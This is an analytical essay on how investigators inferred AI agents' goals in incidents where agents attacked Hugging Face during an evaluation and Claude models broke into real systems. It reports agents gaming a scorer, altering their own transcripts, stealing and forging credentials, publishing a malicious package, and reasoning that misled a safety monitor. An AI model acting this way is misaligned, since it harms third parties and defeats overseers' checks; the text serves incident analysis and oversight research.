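Because of this mistaken belief, the agents looked for ways to make a calculated flag look as though they had earned it. They considered replacing the target with a version that could be exploited, altering the records of their own runs, and interfering with the grading. These projects accounted for most of the activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. Knowing how the scorer worked would have helped, and agents hoped to find clues in the records of other runs. The agent that started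 the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at CyberGym, and asked whether anyone had credentials for the site.

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues looked at the 100 that joined during the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. They had an AI model read the transcripts and tag every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
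|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or trajectories (records of agents' runs) from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

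The model also assigned each agent a primary motive. About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its source code, according to these tags, and roughly 30% were trying to find solutions or other agents' trajectories. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the tags carefully, and they warn that there may be errors.

Of the 100 agents, 97 had the first tag and 89 had the second, so at least 86 had both. The second tag combines two aims, because a trajectory can contain a solution to copy or show how the scorer treated somebody else's attempt. Wijk and colleagues say that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. If the model wrongly put 15 agents in the scorer group instead of the solutions group, the correct group sizes would be about equal.

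However, evidence besides the tags also supports the case for the scorer. The agents could already calculate their flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Before the attack, the group had worked mostly on fooling the evaluation, which fits the tags.

The model tagged at least 41 agents with both the exploration and scorer motives. Wijk and colleagues say that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help and simply hoped to find something interesting. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even if earlier attempts at its task had all failed, their "logs could have novel exploration". Its search was exploratory but also served the wider effort to pass the test.

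The sample covers only agents that joined in one hour, after the discovery of the file-reading flaw and before any agent could run commands on the servers. The agents who organised the work could have different reasons. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's network might connect to the machines running the ExploitGym targets, which would let agents replace those targets with easier ones. It asked others to look for a connection and seemed to lose interest when they found none. An agent with an instrumental aim should behave this way, but the coordinator's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may only have run out of budget.

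### How complete the inside record was

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Selecting transcripts this way can also distort conclusions about motive, because it favours agents that mentioned the intrusion over those that worked on other ways to fool the scorer.

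For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for the board's address. Some overlapped with the first set. To check for gaps, an AI model took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had posted each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and identified the likely agent for another six, leaving one untraced. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Much of the rest was missing because containers had been reset or transcripts ended early.

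This check measured only how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered, so agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from them. Agents also exchanged some files outside the board, including through Hugging Face datasets. Some agents had altered small parts of their own transcripts, and the investigators relied on AI models for most of the reading.

Even so, the inside record was much richer than the outside one. Hugging Face's reconstruction averages about 25 actions per agent, if it includes all 700 attacking agents. Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes).

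### What the outsiders got right and what they missed

The outsiders were right about the agents' broad aim, which was to pass a test dishonestly. The agents attacked Hugging Face because it might hold useful material from the benchmark. The outsiders were also partly right about the solutions, which were probably the main attraction for a substantial minority of agents.

Outsiders missed the role of the scorer, as did Cotra, one of the investigators, at first. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra describes starting the investigation believing that the agents had wanted to steal answer keys, then learning that most had wanted information about the scorer so that they could undermine it.

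The summary of Hugging Face's timeline also refers to "the agent" throughout, although about 700 agents took part and the AI model assigned them different primary motives. An analyst who names a single goal for all of them will be wrong about many, even if it is the most common one.

Some outsiders also misjudged what the agents knew. Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have thought they were cheating. But when Wijk and colleagues had an AI model check between 10 and 30 transcripts, it found that agents often recognised their behaviour was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

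These mistakes affect how people respond. A company that thinks agents are after its answer keys might move the solutions somewhere safer. That would not have addressed the main reason most of these agents gave, because records of other runs would still have attracted them. The aim also matters for judging the danger, since an agent looking for answers wants to avoid doing the task, while one studying the scorer wants to get around the check that would catch it. Cotra found the agents' motives more concerning than those in earlier publicly documented cases of misaligned behaviour.

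### Evidence that could have separated the aims

An agent that wants solutions is about as likely to take benchmark datasets as one that wants information about the scorer, so the five datasets couldn't show which aim the agents had. The table lists observations that could have helped. Its predictions are inferred from the two aims, and nobody has measured how often agents with each aim behave as predicted.

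| Observation | Agent wants solutions | Agent wants to understand the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can already calculate its flag | Has less reason to search | Keeps searching |
| The task is known to be impossible | Has little to steal | Still has a reason to search |
| Search terms | Task number, "solution", "exploit" | "Scorer", "judge", "evaluator" |
| Records it opens in a dataset | Successful runs of its own task | Grading results from many tasks, including failures |
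| Looking at a flag that others have calculated | Welcomes it | Avoids it if it thinks the scorer will notice |

The first observation applies the test for an instrumental action. If agents had wanted only flags, they should have stopped searching once they could calculate the flags. But a solution can also mean a working exploit, and an agent that already has the flag might still want an exploit to make the flag look legitimate. A calculated flag is therefore stronger evidence against the solutions reading when the agent also believes that no legitimate exploit exists.

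OpenAI's figures suggest this was common. No model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The developers' estimate that 30–40% of tasks are impossible is higher than 22%, but both figures can be right if agents passed some impossible tasks by unintended routes, which OpenAI's scorer did not check for.

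Outsiders could have made a rough version of this comparison. The traces contained task identifiers, and the benchmark's developers could have said which of those tasks had a known exploit. If most of them did not, the theory that the agents were stealing solutions would have looked weaker.

Search terms would have been easier to check. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst initially thinks an agent is four times as likely to be looking for solutions as for information about the scorer. If an agent looking for information about the scorer is five times as likely to search for the scorer's source code as one looking for solutions, one such search changes the odds to five to four in favour of the scorer. Two independent searches would make them 25 to four, but searches by agents that share suggestions on a message board are not fully independent.

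The agents' persistence was ambiguous evidence of their aims. By about 6 a.m. on 11 July they were using the file-reading flaw to download private datasets, but hundreds kept trying to gain deeper access. They may have wanted more than solutions. They may also not have found the right dataset yet, since agents were still downloading private CyberGym files on 12 July.

The last behaviour in the table was probably the most revealing. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their own task, because they thought the scorer would disqualify any agent whose transcript showed it. An agent that only wanted the answer would have little reason to avoid seeing it. But the warnings were on the message board inside OpenAI's systems, where Hugging Face couldn't see them, so Hugging Face may not have had enough evidence to identify the scorer as the main target.

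Knowing how OpenAI actually scored the tasks could even have misled an outsider. The agents could calculate flags that would have passed, so they had nothing to gain from attacking Hugging Face. The attack makes sense only if the analyst knows that the agents expected a check that didn't exist. An observer who assumed that the agents understood their situation correctly would have looked for the wrong goal. The model of the alien in the maze relies on the same assumption.

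### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' report. OpenAI had access to more data than the investigators and drew partly on their work, but it stayed closer to the original explanation. It wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example of trying to find or steal a task's solution.

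The report does discuss the agents' interest in the scorer. It says that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. But it treats this as a separate behaviour, not as the main reason for the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

iTnews, which described the two reports together as a change in the story, wrote that the agents had broken in to conceal a cheat they had already pulled off. This is closer to the investigators' account than to OpenAI's, but it leaves out the agents whose main interest was solutions or trajectories.

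The investigators' account of the agents' motive has better support than OpenAI's. It explains why agents that could already calculate their flags kept searching, and it includes rough counts of the reasons the agents stated. OpenAI's explanation is closer to how models usually cheat. OpenAI's review of past training runs found that the vast majority of cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in the version history of code. An analyst who knew only this base rate would reasonably have guessed that the agents went to Hugging Face for answers, but that was less likely because they could already produce the answers themselves.

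## Why would an agent leave something it found unused?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face found many passwords, keys and weaknesses that they seem never to have used. They may have had no interest in what these gave access to, but an agent can also leave something unused because it is saving it for later or gets no chance to use it. The table lists eight explanations, what each predicts in a complete trace, and what each would imply about the agent's goals.

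| Explanation | What the trace should show | What it implies about the agent's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice it | The opening appears in a result, and no later action refers to it | Nothing |
| Could not use it | Failed attempts, or preparations that depend on some other event | The agent wanted it |
| Did not need it | The agent carries on by another route | The agent did not want it for its own sake |
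| Judged it too risky | Harmless tests, or a tool built and then removed | The agent wanted the result, but had more to lose |
| Held back on ethical or scope grounds | The agent avoids this opening, and may report it or ask permission | There is a limit on its methods, but its goal may be the same |
| Saved it for later | The agent copies or labels it, then returns to it | The agent expects to want it |
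| Handed it to another agent | The agent posts it, often after testing it | The agent shares a goal with others, or wants to help them |
| Was cut off | The record stops | Nothing |

An agent that tests, copies or labels an opening has noticed it, which rules out the first explanation. These steps are less useful for telling the other explanations apart. An agent might test a key because it plans to use it, or because it wants to give other agents one that works.

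### Overlooked, unusable or unnecessary

An agent usually sees the full contents of a file it opens, but it can later forget a credential it read there. During the incident, the agents' containers sometimes reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the shared board. Wijk and colleagues found an agent puzzling over its own messages, which it did not remember sending. An agent could forget a credential in the same way. Its trace would show a note about the credential and no further mention of it, as if the agent were saving it for later.

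Failed attempts are easier to interpret. OpenAI describes a GPT-5.6 agent that took temporary credentials from one of Hugging Face's machines and used them to read details of that machine. When it asked for wider listings and stored secrets, the server refused. These requests are good evidence that the agent wanted more than it got, even though it did nothing further with the credentials.

An attack can also be ready and never take effect. Agents placed an altered copy of a target program in Artifactory, their shared package store, under the name of a trusted one. If OpenAI's systems had started or restarted a target, they might have run the altered copy, which the agents could then exploit. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran it. Agents even recruited others to crash their own targets, hoping to trigger a restart. These efforts show how much the agents wanted the altered copy to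 run, which someone who checked only whether it ran would miss.

Sometimes an agent has more ways to get access than it needs. One agent that had several stolen Hugging Face tokens used the one from the most established-looking account, because it thought the owner of a restricted dataset would be more likely to approve a request from that account. An analyst can learn little about the agent's goals from the tokens it left unused, and more from the one it chose. Comparing the accounts might have been enough to guess the reason for that choice without reading the agent's reasoning.

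### Too risky

An agent called 49903 invented the trip-wire, a script that would send the other agents information about the scorer when the scorer read the flag. The agent's final version of the script also seems to have been designed to tamper with the scoring. Shortly before submitting, it reasoned that the tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might cause it to fail in more than 20%, so it deleted the script.

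The agent built a suspicious script and removed it minutes before submitting its work. Wijk and colleagues report that it reasoned by weighing pros and cons, and that it still expected to rely on the calculated flag, which was itself a cheat. An investigator who saw only the actions would naturally conclude that the agent was hiding evidence.

Agents that feared being caught by the scorer also ran harmless tests of methods they didn't go on to use. When one agent asked whether a new method of faking command output could stage a legitimate-looking flag capture, the method's developer said it could, but suggested testing it with a harmless marker for now instead of the flag. A failed attempt might expose the agent to its calculated flag, and the agents wrongly believed this exposure would disqualify it. An analyst who didn't know about that belief might think the agents were only curious about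 the method.

### Wrong, or outside the task

One agent found a key that could reboot or delete the machines running Hugging Face's services. It reasoned that using the key this way posed huge ethical risks and decided against it. It continued to explore Hugging Face's systems with other stolen credentials, and as far as Wijk and colleagues know, it never rebooted or deleted anything.

The actions alone would suggest a simpler, practical reason for leaving Hugging Face's machines running. The agents were working from inside the machines and looking for data on them, so deleting the machines could have destroyed both their access and the data. An agent with no ethical concerns would probably have left the machines running too. An investigator could reasonably infer that the agents were not trying to cause damage, but would have no reason to suspect ethical objections.

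Another agent found email credentials in the outside sandbox the agents had taken over. It considered politely emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). It asked the other agents for "CONSENT_or_VETO". Agent 38148c vetoed the email and advised getting the data directly through Hugging Face, and the agent that had asked appears to have complied.

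Agent 38148c had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded the malicious dataset, so it objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a server. Its veto ruled out one method of getting the data but left the goal unchanged.

An investigator could learn different things from this episode depending on whose records they had. Hugging Face would have seen nothing, because no email was sent. The sandbox's owner might have seen that somebody found the email credentials and concluded that the finder had no use for them. But OpenAI's trace would include the request and the veto even without any chain of thought, because posting a message is an action. Agents that have to coordinate sometimes write their reasons where others can read them, which makes a group easier to interpret than a lone agent.

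A third agent declined to join the attack. It worked out that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account that had uploaded malicious datasets, described this as malicious activity, and decided to avoid it. This is the clearest refusal in the investigators' report, and it would have been the hardest to detect from outside. An agent that refused to attack would look the same in Hugging Face's logs as one that never heard of the attack. Someone inside OpenAI might see from the agent's actions that it learned of the uploads and then did something else, but a lack of interest could also explain that.

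The absence of a report is weak evidence against ethical restraint in these agents, because an agent can hold back without warning anyone. One agent came across what it called a massive security breach at Hugging Face, wondered whether it could notify anyone, and concluded, "No user. Avoid use secrets." A search of the full set of transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

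### Saved for later or passed on

Several openings in the incident went unused for hours before agents used them. On the evening of 11 July, agents found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories, which OpenAI's timeline describes as flagged for later use. Less than an hour later, they extracted a key to the company's VPN, the private network that connects its internal systems. They used the VPN key almost 27 hours later to connect the outside sandbox to the network. An investigator who closed the case at noon on 12 July would have listed the VPN key as unused.

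Agents also held back working attacks. By 03:06 UTC on 13 July they had one ready against Artifactory, but they waited for a signal from other agents. At 08:46 they used it to steal Artifactory's key for signing access tokens, and forged an administrator credential.

OpenAI's timeline shows that agents used this administrator access at 09:16, half an hour after forging the credential. They queried eight administrator-only parts of Artifactory and obtained a full list of its users, groups, permissions and licences. Wijk and colleagues were unsure whether or how agents had used the access.

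From these actions alone, an investigator would probably conclude that the agents were exploring. The investigators' account suggests a more specific use for administrator access. Agents had been trying for days to supply altered targets, and this access would have made that easy. The queries could have been preparation for doing so, but neither report establishes that they were.

Six days later, on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the signing key and code for forging credentials, which earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read. The new agents used them to make their own administrator credential, which Artifactory accepted. Nothing published shows that the earlier agents meant to leave the key for later ones, so an agent may give others access without intending to.

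OpenAI also notes that agents that could forge new credentials did not need to maintain a hidden way back into the system. The Diamond Model treats how hard an intruder tries to keep access as a clue to intent, so that clue would have been misleading here.

Other agents deliberately shared the access they found. The agent that found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July collected 14 from a public dataset, checked that the accounts could write to the site, and posted the credentials on the message board. A GPT-5.6 agent later took a different credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

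An agent that keeps a find private may still be interested in it. One agent considered withholding a method until it had read the data it wanted, partly to keep other agents from crowding in and partly because the service might fix the weakness.

### Runs that stopped early

Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the agents that stopped together at around 01:30 on 12 July, though they did not examine the ends of the runs to confirm this. Those agents came from two batches with different start times, and the investigators did not see agents discussing a shared time when their budgets would run out. The 11 agents that an AI model had classified as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early on 12 July.

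If an outside process killed the agents, the timing of the drop in activity is not evidence about their goals, and anything they had found but not yet used should count as missing data. An investigator who saw only the drop might have concluded that the attackers chose to stop because they had found what they wanted or feared being caught.

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a study before its end. They call these cases censored, meaning they know how long a patient went without the event being studied, but not what would have happened next. Suppose 100 agents each find a working key, and 20 use it in the first half hour. An outside process then kills 50 of the others, leaving 30. Of those, ten use the key in the next half hour and 20 never do.

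Counting every agent that never used its key gives 70 out of 100, or 70%. Leaving out the killed agents gives 20 out of 50, or 40%. Neither figure is a good estimate of the share that would have left the key alone for a full hour. The 70% figure assumes that none of the killed agents would have used the key later, and the 40% figure ignores the half hour in which those agents could have used it and didn't.

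The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the chance of non-use in each period from the agents still running, then multiplies those chances together. In the first half hour, 80% of agents left the key unused, and in the second, 20 of the remaining 30 did, so the estimate for the full hour is 0.80 × 0.67, or about 53%. This assumes that the killed agents would have behaved like the survivors. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 20%, if all 50 killed agents would have used the key, to 70%, if none would have.

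The assumption is doubtful for this incident, because the agents that stopped included the leading coordinators, who were probably more eager to use new access than the agents that remained. It is even more doubtful when agents' own actions end their runs. One agent's record stops about 22 seconds after it successfully faked a command's output, probably because the attempt crashed something it depended on. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes during a similar experiment, and no more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. If bold agents crash more often, the ones that remain will look more cautious than the original group.

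A transcript can also end while the agent is still running. In the investigators' check of 100 messages, three were sent after the sender's transcript had ended, one by half an hour and another by about three and a half hours. The investigators also estimate that resets erased 3–4% of these agents' activity after they found the board. These gaps are a small part of the record, but if an agent leaves a key for later, evidence that it used the key would appear in the missing end.

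Runs that end early also make it hard to interpret PHASEONE[big], the coordinator that seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when agents found no link to the ExploitGym targets. It had already written that a link was unlikely, and had asked for negative results too. Its run may have ended, but an investigator with only the messages would probably conclude that it no longer needed Hugging Face.

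The coordinator's silence is stronger evidence of lost interest the longer the record continues. Suppose that an interested coordinator posts about the attack at random times, every 20 minutes on average, and an uninterested one never does. An interested coordinator would be silent for a given ten minutes 61% of the time, so ten minutes of silence is only about 1.6 times as likely if the coordinator has lost interest. Two hours of silence would be about 400 times as likely, provided that the coordinator was still running and could still post.

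The share of agents that appear to have held back also depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Only about 700 of all 1,200 agents on the board joined, but many of the other 42% had presumably stopped too early or arrived too late to take part, so their absence is not evidence of restraint.

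### What non-use can and cannot establish

An unused opening is most informative when the agent knows about it, can use it, keeps running, and uses similar openings in the meantime. The agent with the reboot key meets these conditions reasonably well. It kept using other stolen credentials, which rules out a general reluctance to use stolen access, so the fact that it didn't delete machines is evidence that it did not want to destroy them.

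Evidence from many agents is stronger than evidence from one. OpenAI's timeline lists no deletion of Hugging Face's machines or data, although agents gained extensive control over them. Suppose 100 agents could have deleted machines, and each had a 1 in 20 chance of wanting to cause damage and, if it did, an even chance of acting on it. The chance of no deletions would be 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. This calculation treats the agents as independent, but copies of a model share habits and the agents followed one another's instructions, so the real evidence is weaker. Even so, it would be surprising for a group that wanted to sabotage the machines to leave them all running.

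Non-use is compatible with almost any goal, which is the argument against relying on it. An agent waiting for a signal leaves the same gap in the record as one that has lost interest. The VPN key and the attack on Artifactory both looked unused until somebody used them. Every investigation also has an end point. Wijk and colleagues could not examine what happened after 13 July, so their investigation did not cover the second use of the signing key. Treating non-use as a lack of interest would most benefit an agent that planned to wait.

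Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. Non-use can count strongly against a particular goal, such as destroying Hugging Face's machines, if an agent with that goal would have acted by then. It is much weaker evidence of why an agent held back. If the agent with the reboot key spared the machines because it needed them, it might delete machines in another task where that helped, but if its ethical objection stopped it, it should leave them alone there too.

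## Can the agent's own account of its reasons be trusted?

Hugging Face's logs could not show why one agent left the company's machines intact when it held a key that could delete them. The agent gave an ethical reason in its chain of thought. Human intruders seldom leave a record of their reasoning, and if investigators could trust such statements, they would have much less need to infer goals from actions. Anthropic largely accepted such statements in July 2026 when it explained three break-ins by its Claude models, but it withdrew part of the explanation within weeks.

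### Four break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described the three incidents, and a later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises that the same outside company had built. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet reachable. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

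The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to break into a fictional company. It read that someone there would install a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Claude published a malicious package under that package's name. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security companies that check new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter a real company's database.

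Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its assigned target, and then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. It decided that the internet it could reach was a replica, broke into a neighbouring system, and stopped after it recognised the name of a real company. The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It later broke into an outside machine and read one person's private information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

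### A belief taken at face value

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in how the model itself behaves. The chains of thought supported this account. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way out of the concern, partly because the year on the systems was 2026, which it took as a sign that they were staged. When security scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted actors.

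The later assessment says Anthropic should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Claude's account of its goal still held after this correction. The models wrote that they were trying to get the flag, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. The written reasoning also explains some side actions that would otherwise look like ordinary crime. Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. According to its chain of thought, it wanted to pay for a phone number, which it needed to get an email address, which it needed to register on PyPI. The trace fits this account, because when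 the model found a free email service that PyPI accepted, it registered without paying anyone.

The belief that made the attack seem acceptable is now in doubt, and this affects how we should expect the model to behave elsewhere. A model that made an honest mistake about its surroundings should stop once it learns the truth, but one that settles on whatever conclusion lets it continue may find another reason to continue.

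### The same evidence out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly reached that judgment for only three outputs, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and taken no position on the other 27%. The gap was smaller for the research model, whose separate copies read 66% of the evidence as real, compared with 31% in its original reasoning.

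The comparison is not quite fair to Claude, because the copies did not see the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. That statement was a good reason to expect a simulation, and cybersecurity exercises often contain realistic details. But it should not have outweighed the other evidence for so long. Suppose the statement made a simulation a thousand times as likely as the real internet, and each output was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent outputs would then make the two about equally likely, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions.

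After finding several genuine internet domains, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". The trouble with this theory is that no ordinary observation could count against it. Claude could reply that the outputs were not independent, since a perfect replica of the internet would look real every time.

An agent whose conduct really depended on being in a simulation would have a strong reason to check whether it was in one. The research model spent about 50,000 tokens deliberating and running tests, though it drew the wrong conclusion from them. Mythos 5 never tested the question systematically. In five places it wrote that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. It wrote none of these while considering a harmful action, but they suggest that it did not much care which was true.

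### Asking the model afterwards

Investigators can also ask a model about its reasons. Anthropic cut the transcripts off at many points, inserted a question from a human, and had the model answer. This simulates interrupting the run.

The internet was real throughout the run, but Mythos 5's answers about whether its actions could affect real systems changed in ways that the evidence doesn't explain. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect in up to 88% of answers. This rate fell to around 15% by about action 250 and was near zero when the package went online. Late in the run, the software condensed the earlier part of the transcript to save space, and the rate jumped to about 40%.

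The answers also depended on who Claude thought would read them. Claude usually denied that it might be doing harm, but it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not see. Anthropic suggests that the model may suppress such concerns when it communicates with people. A less worrying explanation is that Claude took the offer of privacy as a sign that it had something to confess. Anthropic found that the wording of questions generally affected the answers.

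When Claude did admit some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of what the model believed. The model may also have had no settled belief and produced a new estimate each time, in which case neither answer reports the state of mind that led to the attack.

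When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.7, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When Anthropic then asked who had granted this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It had hardly ever raised these questions in its own reasoning.

Such admissions are weaker evidence than they seem. The research model at least partly admitted to biased reasoning in every answer, and fully admitted it in 60%. But two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, admitted bias almost every time when Anthropic gave them the same transcripts as if they were their own. They had not taken the actions, so they could only have recognised the bias by reading the transcripts. The research model may have done the same, so its admissions are better treated as another opinion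 about the transcript than as a memory of its motives.

A model's predictions about its own behavior can be just as unreliable. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

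### Reasons left unwritten

Claude's talk of a simulation could at least be examined, but the chain of thought often omits the reason for an action. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

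Those models are now old, but Dragan and Popa reported a newer measurement in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During a small training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Cheng (2026),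 in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures and notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their chain of thought. An omission rate from one company's model may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

These rates affect how much an analyst can learn from an agent's silence about a motive. Suppose an agent opens the deployment key and its reasoning doesn't mention wanting a credential. An agent that printed the key by accident would never mention wanting one. If an agent that did want the credential would omit this 11.2% of the time, silence is about nine times as likely from the accidental agent. If it would omit this 36.4% of the time, the ratio falls to 2.7. At 75%, the omission rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio is only 1.3. Researchers measured these rates on cheating and hints, and nobody has measured them for opening files,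 but they show how quickly silence becomes weaker evidence as the omission rate rises.

Developers can cause a model to leave things out of its reasoning without penalising the reasoning itself. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments that penalised models only for admitting in their final output that they had cheated in a particular way. The models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning.

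According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic has also applied training pressure to written reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research warns that a misleading chain of thought may lead people to conclude wrongly that bad behaviour was unintentional. Later models could partly inherit the problem if developers train them on reasoning from affected models. If Mythos 5 inherited it, its references to a simulation would be weaker evidence of an honest mistake.

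*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that ordinary training can produce motivated reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a safety rule raises an agent's chance of completing a task from 20% to 80%, and that success is worth 10 points. A monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 30 points. On average, breaking the rule gains 6 points and loses 3 in penalties, so training favours it. Reasoning that makes the violation seem permissible helps the agent earn those points, so training can favour that reasoning too.

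Anthropic's own training data don't clearly support this, and the company did not find a single root cause for the incident. Anthropic used a classifier to look for milder cases, in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The share of Mythos 5's training episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late. However, the classifier could only detect arguments that the model wrote down, so it would have missed a model that learned to break rules without discussing them.

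### Readers who believe what they read

Even complete reasoning can mislead whoever reads it, as it misled Anthropic in July. It also misled an automated monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic ran on the incident transcripts to see whether it would have caught the attacks. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was taking place in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

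Removing the reasoning does not always work, though. The monitor caught the research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it in its reasoning. When given only the model's actions and their results, the monitor flagged nothing. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have a person review the cases where the verdicts differ.

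Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem with the AI analysts they used to study the Hugging Face attack. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often "uncritically adopt[ed]" the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the case and thought the first might have made it sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

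The analysts also made plainer mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it was deliberately misleading them, although they found no specific case of this. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But people could not have read that much material in the time available.

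This also bears on the finding that most of the attackers wanted information about the scorer, because an AI analyst assigned those motives too. An analyst that sympathises with the agents would probably make them look more innocent than they were. It would have less obvious reason to invent an interest in getting around the scorer, so this bias only weakly undermines the finding.

The record of actions in a transcript is not always reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though these alterations were all small.

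### What only the reasoning showed

Despite these problems, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than it trusts edited reruns or analyses of the model's internal activity. It says this is because researchers have the most experience interpreting what models write. Familiarity doesn't make a method accurate, but the Hugging Face investigation gives better reasons for using agents' written accounts.

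The agents' reasoning was often incriminating. One agent knew the attack was outside its task but justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that believed the attack was allowed would have little reason to write this, so it is strong evidence that the agent knew it wasn't. Claude's claim to be in a simulation is much less informative, because an honestly mistaken model and one looking for an excuse would both make it. A statement that excuses an action therefore needs more support from other evidence than one that counts against the agent.

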